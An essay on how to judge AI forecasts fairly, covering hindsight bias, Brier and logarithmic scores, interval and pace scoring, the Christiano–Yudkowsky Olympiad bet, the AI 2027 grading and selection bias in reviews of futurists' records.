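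Experts whose predictions fail may say that the event almost happened, that conditions changed, that only the timing was off, or that forecasting such things was never worth taking seriously. All four defences turn up in arguments about AI. Any of them can be true, so a judge, like Tetlock, should not treat a willingness to consider close calls as simply good or bad.

A forecaster can fairly blame a miss on changed conditions if the change could have caused the miss and if the forecaster had stated the condition in advance or everyone plainly took it for granted. Newell and Simon's forecast about chess made an exception in case computers were barred from competing. If the chess authorities had barred them, Newell and Simon could fairly have said that their forecast was never tested. Hinton has a weaker defence for his 2016 forecast about radiology. If the rules on who may read a scan were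 already in force then, nothing had changed, and he should have allowed for them.

A forecaster who claims that something almost happened needs evidence from before the deadline that it was close, such as a score just short of the target. Anyone who gives credit for near misses also has to make allowance for narrow successes. Yudkowsky would have lost his bet with Christiano if Gemini Deep Think had scored one point fewer, so by the same standard Christiano deserves some credit.

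The claim that only the timing was wrong means little without a new deadline. Hinton's revised forecast about scans names no year, so it can never be proved wrong. The original forecast still missed its date, though a judge can measure by how much. The cause of the delay also matters, because a long delay may mean that the reasoning was wrong too, as with Simon's chess forecast.

A forecaster can fairly say that a forecast was never serious only if they said so at the time or did nothing to make others rely on it. Aaronson could point to the wide uncertainty that he says he stated at the time. Hinton couldn't use this defence, because he cited his forecast when he told people to stop training radiologists. A forecaster who dismisses forecasting as a game after getting one wrong also can't claim credit for the correct ones.

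### Recovering the view from before the outcome

Warning judges about hindsight bias does little. In one case the CIA chapter describes, researchers explained the bias to a group of people and told them to compensate for it, but the group could not. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warnings have no discernible effect. It tentatively suggests that helping people reconstruct how things looked before the event may work better. Because effort alone is not enough, a judge who wants to be fair needs a different method.

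The judge should first collect what existed before the outcome: the forecast itself, the evidence it cited, other forecasts from the same months and any test results that a careful person could have found. Everything should have a date, and the judge should set aside anything from after the event. The study of Nixon's trips shows why nobody should rely on memory for this. It doesn't show that reading old documents removes the sense of inevitability, and it may not, since Fischhoff's students had only the old facts in front of them and were still biased.

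The next step, which has direct experimental support, is to write the case for the opposite result. In a 1988 study that Roese and Vohs describe, physicians read about a patient's symptoms and then learned which of several diagnoses was correct. Those who first had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some. Roese and Vohs call this method consistently effective and report similar results in accounting, law and political analysis.

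Thinking of other ways things could have gone works best against hindsight bias with only two or three alternatives. In experiments, people who had to think of two showed less bias. Those who had to think of ten found it difficult and took the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome had been likely, which made their bias worse.

The CIA chapter suggests that a reviewer ask whether the opposite outcome would also have seemed predictable from the information available. For Hinton, the opposite outcome would be that hospitals had largely stopped hiring radiologists by 2021. Had that happened, many people would probably say it was predictable in 2016, because scans were already digital, deep learning had been improving quickly at recognising images, and hospitals had an obvious reason to want cheaper readings. It is therefore hard to maintain that the failure was obvious in advance. Hinton's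 own phrase, "completely obvious", is just as hard to defend, so his confidence is easier to criticise than the direction of his forecast.

Where possible, people who don't know the outcome should then rate the reasoning. This is the most reliable protection because, like the group that wasn't told how the Gurkha war ended, they can't be biased by a result they haven't heard of. It is also the hardest step to arrange, because almost everyone interested in AI knows what happened to the famous predictions. An organiser can remove names and dates, recruit raters from other fields, and mix failed forecasts with ones that came true, so that raters can't assume every forecast failed. A language model whose training data ends before the outcome might also serve as a rater, but its opinion would be only as good as the model, and the organiser would have to check that it had no access to later facts.

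If no blind rater is available, the judge can compare the forecast with what informed people expected at the time. Their estimates stand in for those of the group that Fischhoff told nothing. Surveys of experts are the best source where they exist, and bets, reviews and published replies can fill some of the gaps. If contemporaries agreed with a forecast, it is unfair to single out one person for carelessness, though the forecast may still have been unreasonable, because a whole field can share a mistake. This evidence also has to date from the time. Gans recalled later that nobody on stage at the 2016 conference objected to Hinton, so a written response from that year would be better evidence. I have found no experiment that tests whether this comparison reduces hindsight bias, and the case for it rests on common sense.

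LeCun's remark about the table is a good one to judge this way because so many people now find it plainly foolish. In 2022 language models did make strange mistakes about everyday physics, and nobody had seen GPT-4, so it would have been reasonable to predict that the next model or two would still get such questions wrong. But LeCun said "never", and there was already evidence against being so sure, such as Branwen's 2020 tests of GPT-3 on Bender and Koller's prompts. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could also have tried several wordings of the table question. A judge could therefore have concluded, before GPT-4 came out, that LeCun had good reason to doubt language models but not to say "never".

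## Scoring probabilities, dates and quantities

When a forecaster gives a number, a judge can measure how far off the forecast was instead of only calling it right or wrong. One outcome is still weak evidence of whether a probability was right. If someone gives an event an 8% chance and it happens, the 8% may have been too low, or it may have been right even though the event was unlikely. One outcome can plainly refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

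With many forecasts from the same person, a judge can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About a fifth of the events that a forecaster put at 20% should happen. But if it rains one day in five, a forecaster who says 20% every day is perfectly calibrated and doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A good score must therefore depend both on calibration and on how well the forecaster distinguishes events that happen from those that don't.

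### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Forecasting tournaments mostly use the Brier score, which *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) traces to a 1950 paper by Brier. If *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

*B* = (*p* − *o*)².

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, so scores from different tournaments may not be on the same scale.

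The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

*L* = −log₂(*p*) if the event happens, and −log₂(1 − *p*) if it doesn't.

Lower scores are better here too, and they are measured in bits. A forecast of 50% scores one bit, and each further halving of the probability given to the true outcome adds another bit.

Under both rules, forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the true chance of the event is *q*, the expected score is

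*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term is the same for everyone who answers the question, so only the distance between *p* and *q* separates one forecaster's score from another's. Scores can therefore compare two people even though nobody ever learns *q*. Aldous (2019) notes in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* that the more accurate of two contestants will probably score better whatever the true probabilities are. That holds over something like a hundred questions, but luck can easily decide the result on a single question.

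The second term also explains why a score means little by itself. It is large for questions with nearly even odds and tiny for near-certainties, so anyone can get an excellent score by answering easy questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* makes the same point about hit rates, since being right every time about whether the sun will rise is not impressive. A score has to be compared with the scores of other people who answered the same question.

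### The Olympiad gold medal

An AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a good example because several people gave probabilities for it years before it happened in July 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Over four months, 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Some were domain experts, and the others were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. They worked first alone and then in teams, and had to write out their reasons (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*). The organisers wanted to see whether the two groups could persuade each other, and the groups mostly couldn't (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Forecasts closed on 31 October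 2022. Superforecasters gave the gold medal a probability of 2.3%, and domain experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*).

The other two forecasts come from an exchange between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky in November 2021. Christiano published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Each gave a probability that an AI built before the contest could win gold at the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 Olympiad, under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, an open challenge to AI researchers. Christiano said 8%. Yudkowsky said "at least 16%", which Christiano treated as exactly 16% after emailing him. They staked their credit as forecasters.

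| Forecast | Probability of gold | Brier score | Logarithmic score (bits) | Logarithmic score if AI had not won gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | 0.955 | 5.44 | 0.03 |
| Christiano, 2021 | 8% | 0.846 | 3.64 | 0.12 |
| Domain experts, 2022 | 8.6% | 0.835 | 3.54 | 0.13 |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | 16% | 0.706 | 2.64 | 0.25 |
| Someone who said 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

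Both rules rank the four forecasts in the same order, but they give different measures of how much worse the superforecasters did than the domain experts. The superforecasters' Brier score is only 14% higher, because both groups were close to the maximum of 1. The two groups' logarithmic scores are 1.9 bits apart, which means the experts gave the true outcome 3.7 times as much probability. A forecast of 0.1% would have had a Brier score of 0.998, hardly different from the superforecasters', but a logarithmic score of almost 10 bits.

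The choice between the Brier score and the logarithmic score can change which forecaster does better. Suppose two events both happen. One forecaster gave them probabilities of 1% and 90%, and the other gave them 8% and 60%. The first has the better average Brier score, 0.495 against 0.503, but the second has the better average logarithmic score, 2.2 bits against 3.4. Both rules are valid. The logarithmic score suits cases where treating a real possibility as almost impossible would be disastrous, and the Brier score suits cases where one extreme miss shouldn't outweigh everything else. The judge should choose a rule before looking at the scores, or report both.

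The table gives only a rough ranking. The tournament's question may have had different terms from the 2021 exchange, and its forecasters could draw on almost another year of AI progress. The experts' figure may also come from very few people, since only nine AI specialists answered the tournament's question about when advanced AI would arrive.

AI Forecast Ledger counts Yudkowsky's side of the bet as a hit. That's fair because he beat Christiano, but at 16% he was still forecasting that the event probably wouldn't happen, and someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored much better. Anyone who quotes the result to show that Yudkowsky predicted the gold medal credits him with a claim he didn't make. He may have believed the probability was higher than 16%, but Christiano invited him to state a higher number in advance for more credit, and scored him on 16% when he didn't.

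The right number to use for Christiano is 8%, because it was his considered forecast and the one he published before the outcome. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he recalled having said "<4%" for the end of 2025 earlier in the conversation, before he had looked at the problems and medal cutoffs. He raised this to 8% when he and Yudkowsky were defining a bet. Scoring him on 4% would double the apparent gap between them.

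### Why two to one is weak evidence

The difference between two people's logarithmic scores, in bits, gives the likelihood ratio between their forecasts, which is the probability one gave the outcome divided by the probability the other gave it. For the gold medal, the ratio is 16% / 8% = 2, or one bit. By Bayes' theorem, someone who had thought Yudkowsky and Christiano equally likely to be the better guide would move to two to one in favour of Yudkowsky, or 67%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92% / 84%, or about 1.1, in favour of Christiano. Christiano worked out in advance that Yudkowsky would outscore him by one bit if an AI won gold, and that he would outscore Yudkowsky by an eighth of a bit if none did.

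Even two to one probably overstates the evidence. A commenter on Christiano's post thought it was far too strong because neither forecaster had put much effort into the question. The commenter suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved his remark about weights into a footnote.

Christiano and Yudkowsky's wider dispute was about whether AI would improve fairly smoothly or make a sudden leap to enormous power (a "hard takeoff"). The Olympiad result would be strong evidence on that question only if it were much more likely on one view than on the other. Christiano explained beforehand that it wasn't, because there was almost no trend in automated theorem proving to extrapolate, few people had invested in it, and he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods. His 8% forecast was mainly intuition about a field he had never worked in. Yudkowsky added that they chose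 the Olympiad only after he had named other events that he thought fitted Christiano's view better than his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years.

The result was still relevant. Christiano had said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That would multiply his odds by 2.3, from 3:7 to 1:1. But someone who began by thinking one view ten times as likely as the other would still think it at least four times as likely after an update of that size.

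The medals also depended on the choice of problems. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Google's and OpenAI's systems each solved the same five problems out of six, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. With a slightly harder set, the same systems might have missed gold. Christiano had allowed for this. He gave AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, but thought that four contests gave it four chances at an easy year. A judge can't fairly count the medals against the 4% forecast as well, because neither system solved the hardest problem.

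It would take many such questions to separate the two forecasters. If 16% were the true probability each time, Yudkowsky would gain on Christiano by an average of

0.16 × log₂(0.16 / 0.08) + 0.84 × log₂(0.84 / 0.92) ≈ 0.05 bits

per question. At that rate, reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 87 independent questions. Forecasters who disagree more sharply can settle things faster. Had Christiano said 1% and Yudkowsky 60%, one gold medal would have been worth almost six bits.

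### Ranges, and how often they should miss

Forecasters usually express uncertainty about a quantity or date as a range. A 90% range is one that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the answer, so about one in ten of a good forecaster's 90% ranges should miss. The ranges are too wide if none ever misses, and the forecaster is overconfident if many do.

In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini invited readers to make their own forecasts. He complained that people with confident opinions about AI tend to be vague. They say, for example, that AI can never reason, when they could make a claim that someone could refute, such as that it will never beat a person at Go. His survey had about 30 questions. Half asked for the probability of an event, and the other half asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer.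 Carlini offered to email people their own forecasts every January from 2026 to 2030, so that they could not misremember what they had said.

A well-calibrated reader who answered 15 range questions should miss one or two. If the questions were independent, such a reader would miss five or more only about 1% of the time. They aren't independent, because faster progress than expected would push many of the answers in the same direction. Five misses in one year might therefore come from a single mistake about the pace of AI, and a judge would need results from several years to distinguish that from general overconfidence.

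Forecasts on the website Metaculus show how serious overconfidence can be. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 16 numerical questions about AI, each with a forecast range that should have contained the answer half the time. Only 2 answers fell inside their ranges, when 8 would be expected. If the questions were independent, a result that bad would happen by chance about once in 500 tries. Both of those 2 questions asked how many research papers would appear in a year, which a forecaster can get roughly right by continuing the trend.

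In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to predict AI scores on MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time scored about 7%. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, superforecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50%. The central guess was too low, but the worse error was that the range around it was too narrow. A forecast of 13% with a range extending to 60% would have earned a far better forecasting score.

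Steinhardt's own forecasts in 2022 were much better calibrated. He gave a probability distribution for the next year's scores, and the actual results fell at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for the multiple-choice test MMLU. Over many forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's results are spread evenly across the percentiles, so two results near the middle are a good sign, though two is a very small sample.

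One way to avoid overconfidence is to give wide ranges. In Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, he wrote that within three to five years language models might do most economically useful thinking better than human experts, or might merely get better and cheaper in ordinary ways. That is honest uncertainty. But a forecaster could guarantee success by making every range enormous, so a judge also has to penalise width. For a 90% range, the interval score is

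(width of the range) + 20 × (distance by which the answer falls outside it).

Lower scores are better. The 20 is 2 divided by the 10% chance of a miss, and with this value forecasters get the best expected score by giving the 90% range they actually believe.

Forecasters in the persuasion tournament predicted when a single AI system would pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning and learning a difficult Atari game from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' 90% range was 2035 to 2120, and the AI specialists' was 2029 to 2100. If the system arrived in 2030, the superforecasters would score 185, which is the 85-year width of their range plus 20 for each of the 5 years they missed by. The specialists would score only 71, the width of their range. If it arrived in 2110, the superforecasters would score 85 and the specialists 271. Until the system arrives,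 a judge can score the probability each group gave to its arrival by a certain year. No arrival by 2034 would slightly favour the superforecasters.

### Scoring by pace: AI 2027

A forecast can get the sequence of events right but the speed wrong. Scoring each item as a hit or a miss would then mark them all as misses and hide what the forecaster got right. Pace is often a better measure. If a forecaster expected something to take *T* years and it took *A* years, events moved at *T* / *A* of the forecast pace. Herbert Simon expected a computer chess champion within ten years of 1957, and it took forty, so the pace was 0.25. This ratio can be used to compare a forecast about next year with one about the next half-century.

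The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, graded its own work this way. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened. They concluded in February 2026 that progress on the measurable items was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. A July 2026 update raised this to about 75%, based on more data and a preliminary analysis.

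The summary figure covers very different results:

| Measure | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon for coding, against the graph first published | Pace of 1 | Pace of 0.66 |
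| The same horizon, against the group's model from April 2025 | Pace of 1 | Pace of 1.04 |

The averaging method makes a large difference. When Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and then combined the categories, they got between 58% and 66%, depending on the method. When they averaged the individual predictions instead, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. This 75% is unrelated to the July update. For example, if one category holds a single prediction with a pace of 0.4 and another holds three with a pace of 1 each, the average over predictions is 0.85, but the average over categories is 0.7.

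Grouping seems the better choice when several predictions are about one thing, since otherwise a forecaster could improve the result by stating the same success three ways. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who were grading their own scenario, also preferred grouping even though it made the scenario look worse, which is reassuring. But someone has to choose the categories, so a fair summary of the February grading would be somewhere between 58% and 84%, probably in the lower part of that range.

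The time horizon graph that the group published in 2025 contained an error, and its curve was not one that their model had produced. Progress matched the model almost exactly (1.04) but was well behind the graph (0.66). Readers saw and relied on the graph, so 0.66 is the score for the published prediction. The 1.04 is evidence about whether the group's reasoning was sound, and it deserves some weight because the model also dates from before the outcome. Quoting only the 1.04 would let forecasters be judged on what they meant to say instead of what they published.

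SWE-bench was the clearest miss. The predicted rise was 13 points, from 72% to 85%, but the actual rise was 2.5 points. Other forecasters also overestimated the score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, while the result was 80.9%. But Lifland and Kokotajlo note that the same forecasters underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Neither group was simply too optimistic or too cautious about AI.

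Small changes in the assumed pace move the later dates by months. If the scenario runs at 65% of its original speed, its transition from automated coding to superintelligence falls between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it falls roughly between August 2027 and December 2028. Both ranges assume that the pace of 2025 will continue. Lifland and Kokotajlo don't expect it to, because they think computing power and the number of researchers will grow more slowly. In February, their adjusted estimate was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

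The forecasters also judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace. One was that AI assistants that could do things like order food would appear in 2025 but struggle to find many users, which seems right. Another was that coding agents would work like employees. The forecasters accepted this as correct in spirit, but conceded that people hadn't used the agents much through Slack or Teams as the scenario described. Grades like these are weaker evidence than the numbers, because the forecasters decided for themselves what the spirit of the prediction was.

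### Errors near 0% and 100%

People often measure a miss in percentage points, which is misleading near the ends of the scale. Suppose a forecaster gives 2% to an event whose right probability is 4%, and 10% to an event whose right probability is 20%. Both forecasts are half the right probability, but the second looks five times as bad because it is off by 10 points rather than 2. An insurer that used either forecast to set prices would charge half of what it needed.

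The scoring rules also treat the two errors differently. The average Brier penalty for an error is its square, so the second mistake is penalized 25 times as heavily as the first. The logarithmic score penalizes it about 5.6 times as heavily. The difference between 2% and 4% may not matter for everyday questions, but it matters a great deal for a rare catastrophe, and a judge who relies on the Brier score will barely notice it.

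Benchmark scores have the same problem near the top of the scale, where a miss of a few points can mean a large relative error in the failure rate. *AI 2027* predicted that the best model's failure rate on SWE-bench would fall from 28% to 15%, but it fell only to 25.5%. The forecast missed by 10.5 points, and the model failed 1.7 times as many tasks as predicted. If the predicted score had been 60.5% and the actual score 50%, the same 10.5-point miss would have meant only 1.3 times as many failures.

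Some benchmarks have a natural floor above zero. On MMLU, where each question has four options, guessing earns about 25%. In Steinhardt's 2021 contest, superforecasters expected the best model to reach 57%, and it reached 68%. After subtracting what guessing would earn, those scores are 42.7% and 57.3% of the available range, which makes the gap nearly 15 points instead of 11. It makes sense to compare success rates when scores are near the bottom of the range and failure rates when they are near the top. Comparing odds works at both ends, as long as a system can't score well by guessing.

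### "No earlier than", "never" and "eventually"

Some forecasts, including many on Rodney Brooks's scorecard, are only that an event won't happen before a certain date. Such forecasts tend to come true because most specific events don't happen in most years. Someone who predicts "not yet" about everything will have an impressive record without knowing anything about the technology.

The persuasion tournament shows how strong this effect is. Its organisers compared the participants with two simple rules, one predicting no change and one continuing the current trend. Individual forecasters, including the superforecasters, did not beat either. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. AI was an exception, since the no-change rule would have missed the Olympiad gold.

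The judge needs a comparison forecast from the same time to decide how much credit a "no earlier than" forecast deserves. Suppose a sceptic gives a technology a 5% chance of arriving by 2032, and it doesn't arrive. If informed people had put the chance at 50%, the likelihood ratio in the sceptic's favour is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, nearly as much as Yudkowsky gained from the gold medal. If they had put it at 10%, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.9, or less than 1.06, so the same correct forecast deserves almost no credit. If nobody recorded a forecast at the time, the judge can use the no-change rule as the comparison, and shouldn't give credit for matching it.

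"Never" has no deadline, so evidence for it can only build up slowly. Against a rival who expects a 10% chance of the event each year, ten years without it give a likelihood ratio of about 2.9 in favour of "never". Against a rival who expects 1% a year, the ratio is only 1.1. A single success then proves "never" wrong. Taken literally, "never" means a probability of zero, and the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty if an event with that probability happens. *Subpar Forecasting, 2024* reports the results of a small forecasting contest in which three people made nine absolutely confident predictions between them. Two of the nine were wrong, and under the contest's rules one such error was enough for a score of minus infinity.

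It would be harsh to apply this to someone who said "never" in conversation, as LeCun did about the object on the table, because few people who use the word mean that they would bet everything they own on it. A judge can score such a remark at both 1% and 5%, which gives 6.6 and 4.3 bits if the event happens, and state that the forecaster chose neither number. Even 4.3 bits is a worse score than Christiano's for the gold medal.

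The optimists' version is "eventually", as in Hinton's revised forecast about scans. Such a forecast deserves no credit until the event happens. Even then, it deserves credit only compared with people who said the event wouldn't happen, and none for its timing.

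## Judging a forecaster's or a group's whole record

A forecaster's average score depends on which forecasts are counted. Someone who made 500 predictions and got 20 right was accurate 4% of the time, but can still publish an impressive list of 20 successes. Dan Luu, an engineer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists in 2022, found that almost all of them counted only their hits. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is often said to be 86% accurate, a figure the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis got by counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu checked the list that Diamandis cited and put the accuracy at 7%.

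### How selection decides the verdict

Critics can select only the failures. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions labels its entries either "closed (falsified)" or "open", so it has no label for a prediction that came true. That is reasonable for a catalogue of failures, but nobody can use it to work out how often predictions fail.

AI Forecast Ledger also records hits, which is a better design, but its editors pick the "loudest" predictions, and bold claims with early dates tend to be loud. It also has only five settled forecasts, and one hit in five is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72% (a 95% interval).

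Leaving out vague claims can make a forecaster's record look better than it is. If someone makes ten clear predictions that come true and ninety that nobody can score, the score is 100%, although most of the predictions were useless. A judge should therefore report how many predictions were too vague to score.

Public predictions are already a selected sample before a judge looks at them. AI Impacts (2015), a group that studies AI forecasts, argues that people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to say so in public, partly because people like to state beliefs that they think others don't hold. Surveys also reach people with nothing striking to say, and their median dates are later by less than a decade. Optimists may also be more likely to join the field. In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts estimates that this makes collections of predictions too early by something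 on the order of decades. Both figures are very rough.

Collections of forecasts can miss what most of a field expected. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one well-known collection came from just three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. By then, most of the field was much less optimistic than Simon and Minsky had been in their famous predictions.

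### Choosing the sample before scoring it

A judge can prevent most of these problems by fixing the sample before looking at any outcomes:

1. Name the forecaster or group, the sources to search and the dates to cover.
2. Define what counts as a prediction, and collect every statement that fits.
3. Merge repeats of the same forecast, but keep revisions as separate entries with their own dates.
4. If the list is too long to score, draw a random sample from it.
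5. For each forecast, write down the deadline, the evidence that would settle it, the rule for near misses and a comparison forecast from the same time.
6. Group the forecasts that depend on the same trend.
7. Have at least two people score them separately, then publish the whole list, including the vague and unresolved items.

Sometimes the forecaster has already set which predictions to judge. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* lists 100 technology predictions. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight experts independently judge all 100 on a five-point scale, according to Open Philanthropy. Kahn and Wiener had published the full list decades earlier, so nobody could pick only the convenient predictions afterwards.

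### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 timelines

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the median answer if the source was a group of experts. This made the dates easy to compare, but it discarded the forecasters' uncertainty and gave a survey of experts the same weight as one journalist's guess.

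The predicted dates for human-level AI in Armstrong and Sotala's study were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 predictions labelled expert, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had shown no special skill. They also found little support for the popular idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before they die, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

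Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the public dataset had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how people arrived at their dates, in which "expert authority" was one of eight answers. Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and I. J. Good therefore appeared in both groups. The expert group included Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote about Shakey, but not the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was a mistake.

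Armstrong then regrouped the data by profession, counting people who work specifically on AGI separately from other AI researchers.

| Group | Share predicting human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but their predictions differ, so the paper doesn't support people who cite it as proof that experts and amateurs make the same predictions. The table can't show which group was most accurate, because nobody had built human-level AI.

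The same problem weakens another of the paper's arguments. Armstrong and Sotala found that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like the others, and took this as a sign that the newer ones might share their faults. But every prediction whose date had passed by 2012 was bound to be a failure, so there were no successful ones to compare them with. The most secure finding is that forecasters disagree widely, because if their dates are fifty years apart, most of them must be badly wrong.

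### Karnofsky and Luu on futurists

Holden Karnofsky and Dan Luu both reviewed futurists' records in 2022 and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they had not become famous by being right, and considered only their non-fiction. The research group Arb collected 475 files, about a third of that non-fiction, and hired people to score the hundreds of predictions it found there. Arb also rated how difficult the predictions were and offered $5 for each correction to its data.

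Karnofsky looked only at predictions for at least 30 years ahead and found that Asimov got about half right, including some that were far from obvious. Clarke was right about as often, but his correct predictions were less impressive, and Heinlein got about 35% right. Karnofsky called the overall record "fine" but admitted that there was no clear standard for "fine".

Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and was much less impressed. Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others had made predictions that were too vague or too far in the future to score. Luu added some better forecasters from memory for comparison, and acknowledged that choosing them this way could bias the results. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. His record shows good judgement about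 which bets to take, but comparing it with a hit rate on bold predictions about 2050 would be misleading.

Much of the disagreement is about scoring. Karnofsky left near misses out of his percentages, while Luu counts them as misses. If a forecaster has 40 hits, 40 misses and 20 near misses, Karnofsky's method gives 50% and Luu's gives 40%. Luu also objected that Arb had marked some statements as right that couldn't be wrong, such as one that something "may well" happen. A judge should follow Luu on both points. But even after adjusting for near misses, Luu found that the three novelists did significantly better than the futurists on Wikipedia's list.

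Karnofsky and Luu also read the same data on Kurzweil differently. Volunteers had rated 105 of his predictions for 2019 from 1 (true) to 5 (false), and Karnofsky relied on a summary in which 12% of the ratings were "true". Luu pointed out that volunteers could skip predictions, so this isn't the share of predictions that came true. When Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true". Luu is right about the 12%, but averaging is harsh. If four people rate a prediction 1 and a fifth rates it 4, the average is 1.6, which rounds to 2 rather than to "true".

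Karnofsky and Luu also had different aims. Karnofsky was answering the claim that long-range forecasting is hopeless, and getting a third to a half of specific predictions right is enough to answer it. Luu wanted to know whose methods people should rely on today, which sets a higher standard. The better forecasters in Luu's review knew their subjects in depth and studied their own mistakes. That pattern is plausible, but Luu chose most of those forecasters knowing they had done well.

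### Luu on Ed Zitron

In 2026 Luu reviewed the writer Ed Zitron's record in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, choosing him because he was the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had seen. According to *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, a summary on another blog, Luu found one wrong prediction after another.

Luu examines one case in detail. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said big technology companies were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. From 2023 to 2025, Meta's annual revenue rose from $135 billion to $201 billion, Alphabet's from $307 billion to $403 billion and Microsoft's from $228 billion to $305 billion. All three were still growing by at least 18% a year in the first half of 2026.

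Zitron's claim that Meta was dying had no deadline, but his reason for it was about the present, and these figures show that it was wrong. Luu also checked the evidence behind it. For Meta, Zitron had cited a fall in Facebook users, apparently based on an outside company's tracking data, while Meta's own figures showed no lasting decline. For Google, he blamed one executive for damaging its search engine. Even if that were true, YouTube and Google's cloud business could have kept the company growing.

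Luu also points out that accurate predictions can rest on poor reasoning, and vice versa, so a judge reviewing a whole record should grade the reasoning separately. That grade may be the better guide to future accuracy, since a forecaster who was right by luck has no sound method to reuse. Zitron gets poor grades for both accuracy and reasoning, at least for this talk. But the review covers one person, whom Luu chose because he was prominent, so it can't show that sceptics in general reason badly.

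### Two reviews that seem to conflict

Epoch AI analysed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025 and found that the median forecasts for AI benchmarks were mostly close. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. The table shows Epoch AI's main results.

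| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
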